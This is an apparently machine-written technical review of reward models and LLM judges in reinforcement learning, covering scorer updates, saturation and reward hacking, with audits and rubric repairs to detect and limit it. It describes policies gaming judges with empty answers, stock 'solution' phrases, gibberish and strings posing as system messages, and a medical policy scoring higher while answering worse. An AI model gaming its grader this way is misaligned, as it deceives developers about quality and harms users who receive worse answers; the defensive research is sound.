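# Reward models and judges that change or degrade during reinforcement learning, and how to detect their exploitation

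## How learned scorers train a model, and three ways their scores change meaning

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it write answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often do the scoring by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests. Medical advice, essays and open conversation can't be checked this way, so developers use a second model to score them. They train or prompt this model to approximate a careful human reader's judgment, but it makes errors. Training then pushes the first model towards whatever the second one scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

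The model in training is the *policy*, the general term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions (a language model's actions are the words it writes). The *scorer* is whatever turns a response into a reward. One step of training runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes several different responses to each prompt. These form a group.
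3. The scorer gives every response a number.
4. An optimiser adjusts the policy's weights, so that responses which beat their group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

The next step starts from the slightly altered policy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran this loop with 16 responses per prompt from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used GPT-4o-mini to score them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other open-ended tasks, used 64 prompts with 8 responses each for 300 steps. That is 153,600 scored responses in one run, far more than anyone will read. People usually look at the reward curve, which plots the average score at each step, and at a few *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy saved during training.

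### Reward models, judges and rubrics

Scorers come in two main forms. A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data to give a response a numerical score. Its training examples are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a human annotator preferred. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

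$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and two reward models trained on the same pairs can give the same response quite different scores.

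A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade responses. It needs no preference training, and developers can change its behaviour by editing its prompt. Many judges grade against a reference answer or a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the judge decides for each criterion $j$ whether the response meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

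$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall that the response avoids. A hypothetical medical rubric with one criterion of each kind would have weights that sum to 2.9. A response that gives the essential advice and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A response that omits the essential advice but meets the other three criteria gets the same score, because a weighted sum lets lower-weighted criteria together make up for a missing essential one.

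Developers vary this recipe. Some give penalty criteria a negative weight and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Others give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall grade, which did best in Gunjal and colleagues' own tests, although a single grade is harder to inspect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that when the judge returns graded scores instead of yes or no, two criteria of equal weight can contribute unequal gains, even if the judge correctly separates met from unmet on both. A strong model can write the rubrics once, before training, but the judge must run on every response at every step, so *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a cheaper model as the judge.

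### From scores to updates

Most of the rubric-based work uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each response with its siblings. For a response with reward $r_i$, the *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

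with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change.

Suppose four responses to one prompt get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.7, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.14, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge becomes more lenient and adds 0.1 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. The policy learns the same thing as before, even though the average reward on the training curve has jumped by 0.1.

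Dividing by the standard deviation has its own side effects. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 also give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge, drives as strong an update as a gap of 0.2. A lone success gets a larger advantage than a common one. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful response gets 1.73, while with 1, 1, 1 and 0, each successful response gets only 0.58. If the judge wrongly accepts one bad answer to a hard prompt and rejects the rest, the update pushes the policy strongly in the wrong direction. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this *advantage collapse* depends only on the rewards being equal, however many of the responses were wrong.

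Many training runs add a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The run then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that the policy has come to write a thousand times as readily as the reference model costs 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35 of reward. The charge is the same whether the unusual response is brilliant or a trick. A KL penalty thus limits how far the policy can travel to reach the scorer's errors, and limits equally how far it can travel towards better answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the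 same trade: a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation (reward that keeps rising while real quality falls), but training may need more steps. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no penalty by default, and raising it restored the quality of the answers only once learning had stopped.

### Why every learned score is a proxy

Developers care about an answer's truth, relevance, tone and fit to the situation of the person asking, but a scorer returns only one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for the reward that developers would give if they could state and measure everything they care about, and $\tilde r$ for the *proxy* that training uses instead. A reward model is a proxy because it combines many annotators' mixed preferences into a single scale. A judge is one because it approximates another model's estimate of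 those preferences, including whatever that estimate misses. A program that checks final answers is also a proxy, because it ignores whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

A proxy can work well early in training, when the policy's responses are much like those the developers used to build and test the scorer. On such responses, high scores and real quality tend to go together. Optimisation then moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially those that output only a number, still generalise poorly when the domain, difficulty or format shifts.

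Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the danger precise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected reward under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ such that

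$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 under the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 under the proxy and 2 in truth. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is safe, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or does not, because any change that raises the proxy score adds at least 1 to the true reward, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1.

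That safety disappears once policies can choose actions with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across the set of all such policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the proxy and true reward increase in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

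This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts a reversal between any two policies, even if no plausible training run would come near them. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. Informative proxies without any reversal do exist for finite sets of policies, such as the saved checkpoints of one run, subject to a small condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem. Determining whether a particular run has gone wrong therefore requires measurement.

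A later definition comes closer to such a measurement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Under its criterion, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking is possible if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. An auditor can at least approximate that comparison by comparing the model before and after training. However, the criterion misses milder cases, where a policy earns part of its reward from the scorer's mistakes but its answers also improve enough that it still earns more true reward than the reference policy.

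### Three conditions

A score of 0.8 at step 300 may not mean the same thing as a score of 0.8 at step 0. One possible reason is a *scorer update*, a deliberate change to the scorer during training. Developers add criteria to a rubric, rewrite the judge's prompt, or retrain a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) retrained its reward model because the old one might no longer suffice for the current policy, and newer systems such as *RARE* (2026) revise their rubrics mid-run.

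The scorer can also lose *discriminative power* while staying fixed. Discriminative power is how well the scorer separates better from worse among the responses the policy currently produces, so it depends on both the scorer and the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across a policy's responses, and that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A common cause of low discriminative power is *saturation*, in which nearly all responses get close to the top score. At step 0, perhaps a third of the responses name a correct dose, and the criterion "names the correct dose" separates them usefully. By step 200 all of them do, so the criterion is still valid but no longer provides any reward signal, as *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought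 Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) observes of criteria that every response satisfies.

*Exploitation* occurs when the policy gains reward through the scorer's errors or omissions instead of through better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a clear case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The trained policy also wrote four times as much as the original model. Told "My baby has a fever", it produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not get lost in verbose text. A language model rather than a clinician graded both measures, which weakens the evidence somewhat. But two judges from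 different model families, shown the answers without any rubric, also preferred the original model's answers, in about 66% and 94% of pairs.

In both of the last two conditions, the score has become a poor guide to quality, but the errors differ. A scorer with weak discriminative power gives tied or noisy scores to answers that differ in quality, and these errors don't consistently push the policy toward any one kind of bad answer. Exploitation requires a systematic error, in which some kind of bad answer reliably outscores better ones, and a policy that writes such answers often enough for training to reinforce them. Each condition can occur without the other. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that policies exploited judges with high average accuracy, while a judge with known flaws went unexploited when the policy hardly ever produced the responses that would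 trigger them.

These conditions can also cause one another. *AMARIS* (2026) adds harder criteria when scores saturate, so a loss of discriminative power leads directly to a scorer update. New criteria can create new loopholes. Once every response in a group uses a successful exploit, they all get the same high score and their advantages collapse, which could be mistaken for the effect of an easy rubric.

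### What a reward curve leaves open

Let $s_t$ be the scorer and $\pi_t$ the policy at step $t$. The reward curve plots the average of $s_t(x,y)$ over prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that $\pi_t$ writes. Both the scorer and the policy can change with $t$, and the formula doesn't include the true quality of the responses. Three invented runs, each with its mean reward at steps 0, 100, 200 and 300, illustrate how much the curve leaves unknown.

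The first curve rises from 0.50 to 0.64, then falls to 0.51 and 0.49. The developers may have added two demanding criteria at step 150, which lowered the scores even though the answers kept improving. The scorer update may instead have closed a loophole, so the policy lost credit it had never deserved. If the scorer didn't change, the policy may have got worse because the scores were nearly tied and its training updates followed noise.

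The second is flat, with scores of 0.91, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.92. A policy can produce this curve by mastering an easy rubric or by putting the same judge-pleasing phrase into every answer. The curve is also flat when the rubric grows stricter at the same pace as the policy improves, in which case training is going very well.

The third rises: 0.45, 0.58, 0.70, 0.79. The policy may have really improved, or it may be exploiting the scorer, as when the medical policy above improved on the score it trained for while its answers got worse. Somebody may also have replaced the judge with a more lenient one partway through, in which case some or all of the gain may come from that change. Even real improvement can bring the policy's scores so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between its answers.

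Each of these cases needs its own comparison, either on saved responses or with a measure from outside the training loop. Smoothing the curve or plotting it more often will not settle any of them.

| Condition | What has changed | Question a test must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer update | The scorer: its criteria, prompt or weights | Does the same saved response now get a different score? |
| Loss of discriminative power | The policy's responses, which the fixed scorer no longer separates by quality | Among the responses the policy writes now, do the better ones still score higher? |
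| Exploitation | The policy's responses, which now collect credit through the scorer's errors or omissions | Has quality risen along with the score, by a measure that played no part in training? |

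## Auditing a judge before training

A judge's error affects training only if the policy writes responses that trigger it, so a full audit tests both the judge and the policy. The main studies of 2025 tested only the judge.

### Probing the judge alone

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a collapsed training run. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct, although its prompt contained the reference answer. The team then gave a range of judges ten such empty answers, some only a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 12.4% and o1 6.0%.

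Ordinary evaluation does not reveal this problem. On normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 against 0.90). Using a larger judge doesn't reliably help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models accepted fewer empty answers than the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the 72-billion model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

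The same judge's false-positive rate can also vary widely between tests. Claude 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on general questions from many subjects and 25.6% on competition mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried 13 kinds of bad answer on 471 mathematics problems and found that Qwen2.5-72B, which did so badly above, accepted only 1.2% on average. The prompt probably explains much of the difference, because theirs left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. An audit should therefore use the exact combination of model, prompt and type of task that training will use, since the false-positive rate depends on all three.

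Huang and colleagues also trained policies with the judges and found that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. When they used the fine-tuned judge in the reward, the training score surged at around step 450 while GPT-4o's grades for the policy's answers fell. The policy had begun to write lone symbols and long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for a policy trained with the judge before fine-tuning and 55.0 for one trained with the rule-based checker alone.

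The original judge accepted 23.6% of symbol-only answers in the static probe, not far below the fine-tuned judge's 29.5%, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the flaw, which may be right but doesn't give an auditor anything to measure.

### The audit in order

Lyu and colleagues supply the missing measurement. If a training step uses $N$ responses, the policy produces pattern $f$ with probability $\hat p_f$ (its *propensity*), and the judge accepts that pattern with probability $\text{FPR}_f$ (its false-positive rate), then the pattern earns on average

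$$E_f = N \cdot \hat p_f \cdot \text{FPR}_f$$

rewards per step. This product is the pattern's *exposure*. The audit has five steps:

1. **Collect known kinds of bad response.** Lyu and colleagues took 13 families from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Some have no content, some claim to be correct without any working, and some address the grader, for instance by posing as a system message. Each family needs a detector that recognises it in sampled text. Theirs flagged none of 12,500 genuine reference solutions.
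2. **Measure how often the judge accepts each.** They paired one string per family with 471 problems, using the judge's training prompt and settings. The exact string matters, because its acceptance rate can differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.
3. **Sample the starting policy.** They drew 16 responses to each of 250 problems, which makes 4,000 samples, or about 5% of what one run generates, and counted the patterns.
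4. **Multiply the two rates** and rank the patterns by exposure.
5. **Record the prediction** before training starts, including the pattern the policy should exploit first and roughly when. After a collapse it is easy to find a reason why that particular loophole was the obvious one.

Suppose a run uses 256 responses per step. The policy produces pattern A 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so the judge rewards A about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.60). The policy produces pattern B only 0.5% of the time, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so the judge rewards B about 1.2 times per step. Pattern A is therefore the bigger danger when measured by exposure, although a probe of the judge alone would rank B higher.

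Exposure $E$ also roughly predicts the step $t$ at which exploitation begins. Lyu and colleagues fitted $\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln E$, so $t$ is close to inversely proportional to $E$. For A, the fit predicts that exploitation begins at about step 89, with a 90% window from roughly step 47 to step 165. B's exposure is below 1.92, the lowest at which exploitation of any pattern began within the 300 steps of their main runs.

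### Testing the prediction

The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such responses by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 samples matched any of the 14 families. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by bad strings so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these proportions across three starting policies, so every pattern appeared in every proportion while the judge's acceptance rates stayed fixed.

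They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, for 300 steps each, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Twenty-four core runs covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and the three starting policies. Nine more tested whether the result transferred to three held-out judges, and three control runs had no planted patterns. Every ten steps, they measured the share of outputs that showed a pattern and were wrong but that the judge approved. A pattern counted as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

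In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, and in 5 it ranked highest on neither factor.

The team also measured how well each score separates exploited patterns from the rest. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the core runs, exposure reached 0.974 and the false-positive rate alone reached 0.937. The gap is small because most of the 14 patterns have low acceptance rates and are never exploited, so any score that ranks them at the bottom does well. The two scores differ more on the harder test of identifying the first exploited pattern.

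| Score | First exploited pattern named, main runs | AUROC, core runs | Named, two-pattern runs | Named, masked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 | cannot rank patterns | cannot rank patterns |

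An obvious objection to the main runs is that bad strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues addressed this with six further runs that planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs in which the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's factors. The pattern with higher exposure won in all six runs. In four, it had 3.6 to 5.6 times the other pattern's propensity but a lower acceptance rate. In the other two, it had about three quarters of the other's propensity, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

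Judge accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, scoring 0.379 against a chance level of 0.5. It was scored on the assumption that less accurate judges are easier to exploit, so a score below 0.5 means that the exploited patterns tended to belong to the more accurate judges. Four core judges are too few to establish a general rule, and no policy exploited the most accurate one.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned judge that had failed for Huang and colleagues with its base model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 0.979 against 0.933. But it accepted two of the planted strings on 63% and 61% of problems, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies from all three starting points exploited the fine-tuned judge, while policies from only one exploited the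 base model. An accuracy test uses ordinary right and wrong answers, so a judge can improve on the test while becoming more likely to accept strings that the test doesn't include. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the fine-tuned judge also had the question in its prompt and the base model did not.

Other experiments also find that propensity matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, describes arithmetic tasks with planted flaws, in which the damage tracked a trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it earned. One planted keyword cut first-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied the initial share of bad responses among those the checker accepted. When that share started at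 one half, correctness fell as acceptance rose, but when it started at one tenth, both rose throughout the recorded period.

The timing prediction is less secure than the ranking. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation always began inside the predicted window but early, at 0.62 to 0.73 of the predicted step. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 coding runs and defined onset as the first step at which half the responses exploit a loophole. A policy that exploited more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach onset. Changing the learning rate, prompt order or number of responses per prompt also moved the onset substantially, even from the same starting policy. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset for unseen 4-billion-parameter runs with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five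 real runs of each target set-up. Developers who need to predict when exploitation will begin may therefore do better with a few cheap pilot runs than with a formula derived from a different set-up.

### Why hard prompts raise the stakes

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. Twelve pairs of main runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge in the hard run but not in the easy one, and no pair showed the reverse.

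The judges were no more gullible on hard problems. In the first ten steps they accepted 14.7% of the bad patterns on both sets. The difference lies in what an accepted answer is worth, since GRPO rewards a rare success more than a common one. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses, an accepted one receives the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard prompts, so each acceptance was worth 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted around two thirds of responses to easy prompts, where each acceptance was worth 0.7 to 0.8.

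Rejections count too. On average a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group. Take pattern A from the example, with its 60% acceptance rate. On hard prompts, where ordinary responses pass 20% of the time, A does far better than average and training reinforces it. On easy prompts, where they pass 65% of the time, A does slightly worse than average, so training discourages it, even though its exposure is still 3.1. Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score,

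$$\hat p_f\,\frac{\text{FPR}_f - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. It raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because it stopped ranking harmless patterns on easy prompts so high.

The hard and easy sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But the advantage is calculated the same way regardless of the source, and that calculation creates a trade-off. Developers often drop easy prompts because the policy learns nothing from groups of uniformly good answers, but a judge's mistakes matter most on the harder prompts that remain. An audit should at least measure $\hat p$ and $q_0$ on the prompts that will be used in the run.

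### Patching one loophole

If an audit finds one dangerous pattern, the natural response is to block it. After recording new predictions, Lyu and colleagues simulated this response by repeating four of the core runs with one pattern automatically rejected.

In two runs, blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern the policy exploited, because the policy had not been about to exploit the blocked one. In the other two, blocking the pattern the policy had previously exploited moved exploitation to a different pattern and delayed its start by only 10 and 20 steps.

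The pattern with the highest exposure won in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the highest-exposure pattern 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the starting policy's outputs. The pattern therefore had almost no advantage over an ordinary answer, and it never grew. The second score accounts for this baseline but was also wrong in that run, where it was highest for a pattern that came close on both measures.

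The first pattern to win may not last either. In six of the main, masked and two-pattern runs, another pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of the two-pattern runs, the later pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once most responses in a group use the same pattern, its reward is close to the group average, so it no longer earns an advantage. A pattern with a higher acceptance rate does, provided the policy still sometimes writes it. In one run, the second pattern had the higher acceptance rate, but the policy had stopped writing it, and the first pattern remained dominant.

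Pattern B, with an exposure of 1.2 and a 90% acceptance rate, could take over from A. So an auditor should fix the predicted winner together with any pattern that the judge accepts more often, even if that pattern's exposure looks negligible.

### What the audit can miss

The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, one training algorithm and problems with whole-number answers. The 33 seeded main runs started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent. More important, the experiment depended on planting, which makes it unlike most real runs. None of the three control runs led to exploitation, and an accurate audit of their policy would have reported exposures close to zero.

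If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so at 256 responses a step its exposure is at most 0.19. The timing formula then puts the earliest likely onset at around step 1,500, though this extrapolates well beyond the data behind the formula. An audit of this size can perhaps rule out exploitation of a pattern for a few hundred steps, but not for a few thousand. In Huang and colleagues' training run, which had no planted exploit, onset took about 450 steps.

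Both factors can also drift. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The rejection rate may fall in the same way as a policy improves during training, so acceptance rates measured at step 0 would understate how often the judge accepts wrong answers later.

The biggest gap in the audit is the list of patterns, because it covers only tricks that someone has already thought of. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that, while training against a judge, learned to fill its actions with strings resembling increasingly complex code until the judge accepted them. The developers fixed the judge by adding a general style check, but only after they had seen the exploit. A list can also become outdated. Lyu and colleagues tried their 14 strings on Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, and it accepted each one on at most 1.5% of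 problems. The newer judge may be sound, or it may only resist tricks published before its release.

An auditor can extend the list by searching for flaws automatically. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates answers meant to fool programmatic checkers and looks for those on which a checker and a stricter version of it disagree. Zhao and colleagues searched for text similar in meaning to strings that already fooled judges, and found new strings that did too. These searches add candidates, but the auditor still has to sample the policy to learn which ones matter.

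### Repairing the judge or the rubric first

The easiest fix is to choose a better judge. Huang and colleagues found that judges that output only a verdict resist bad patterns far better than judges that write out their reasoning first. They suggest that text in the answer can steer the judge's reasoning and therefore its verdict. When they trained a policy against a verdict-only judge, the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in six runs with a smaller judge from the same family.

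Developers can also retrain a judge. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, even though the added data contained none of them. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Both results come from static tests with reference answers.

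Open-ended tasks often have no reference answer, so a judge may score answers against a rubric. The judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if no criterion covers what is wrong with it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

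Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training starts. An attacker model writes an answer intended to pass every criterion while failing the task, and states what is wrong with it. If the judge gives the answer full marks, a second model, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and serious. If so, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

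Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where a good rubric should score the better answer higher. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one go. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer, the average fell to 71.69%, and on two of the nine sets the "repaired" rubrics did worse than the originals. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

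They then trained three small policies on 2,000 user queries with each method's rubrics. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, though its lead was sometimes very small (a win rate of 53.91% against 53.81%). It raised the smallest policy's length-corrected win rate from 15.62% to 24.34%, compared with 22.84% for the best competing method. All three policies also did best on average with RubricArmor's rubrics on 1,000 difficult healthcare conversations, graded against physician-written criteria not used in training.

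These results are more direct evidence of better training than of less exploitation. Yang and colleagues did not track exploitation during the runs, and they call their evidence on it indirect. The same underlying model was also the attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a defect it doesn't detect will probably remain after every round. RubricArmor finds answers that a rubric would wrongly accept, as the static probes did for judges, but its attacker doesn't use the policy, so it does not estimate how often the policy would write them. To estimate this, developers would still have to sample the starting policy, grade its answers with the repaired rubric and read those with suspiciously high scores.

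## Scorers that are updated on purpose during training

An audit before training covers the responses the policy writes at the start. Training changes those responses, so some developers also update the scorer during the run, in some systems at every step.

### Why a fixed scorer goes out of date

Criteria can become too easy as a policy trains. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy's responses at step 0 with its responses after 120 steps of training on fixed rubrics. On a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, the mean score rose from 0.878 to 0.945, and the share of groups in which every response got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. If that checklist had been the only reward, these tied groups would have provided no training signal. With a scorer that graded on a continuous scale, the share of tied groups fell from 50% to 34%, so saturation depends on the form of the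 score as well as on the criteria.

A fixed rubric also misses behaviour that its writers did not foresee. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds a true but unneeded detail about solubility. Both get full marks, although Rezaei and colleagues want the scorer to reward the first addition and discourage the second.

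Even a good rubric may suit only one stage of training. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRubrics* that the same criteria can be too strict at first, giving a weak policy uniformly low scores, and too easy later.

The longer a scorer's error stays in place, the more damage it does. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, show this for an idealised form of training, in which each step multiplies a response's probability by $\exp(\eta_t r_t)$ and then rescales. Let $y^+$ be a better answer and $y^-$ a worse one, $r^*$ their true quality and $\Delta_t$ the scorer's error at step $t$. After $T$ steps,

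$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y^+)}{\pi_T(y^-)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)} + \sum_{t<T}\eta_t\big[r^*(y^+)-r^*(y^-)\big] + \sum_{t<T}\eta_t\big[\Delta_t(y^+)-\Delta_t(y^-)\big]$$

Suppose the starting policy writes the better answer four times as often as the worse one. The better answer should get 0.10 more reward, but the scorer's error favours the worse answer by 0.15, and $\eta$ is 1. The left-hand side starts at 1.39 and falls by 0.05 per step, so after 28 steps the worse answer is more likely. If the developers cut the error to 0.05 at step 20, the value stops falling at 0.39 and rises by 0.05 per step. This is a reason to correct errors early, although the formula doesn't show whether a particular correction is right.

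### Retraining a reward model

The oldest remedy is to retrain the reward model. Developers sample responses from the current policy, ask annotators which of two they prefer, train the reward model on the new comparisons and resume reinforcement learning. Retraining changes the model's weights but usually not the form of the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used such rounds. In *CARE*, Li and colleagues describe periodically collecting human feedback as the standard remedy for an exploited reward model, but say it is slow and costly.

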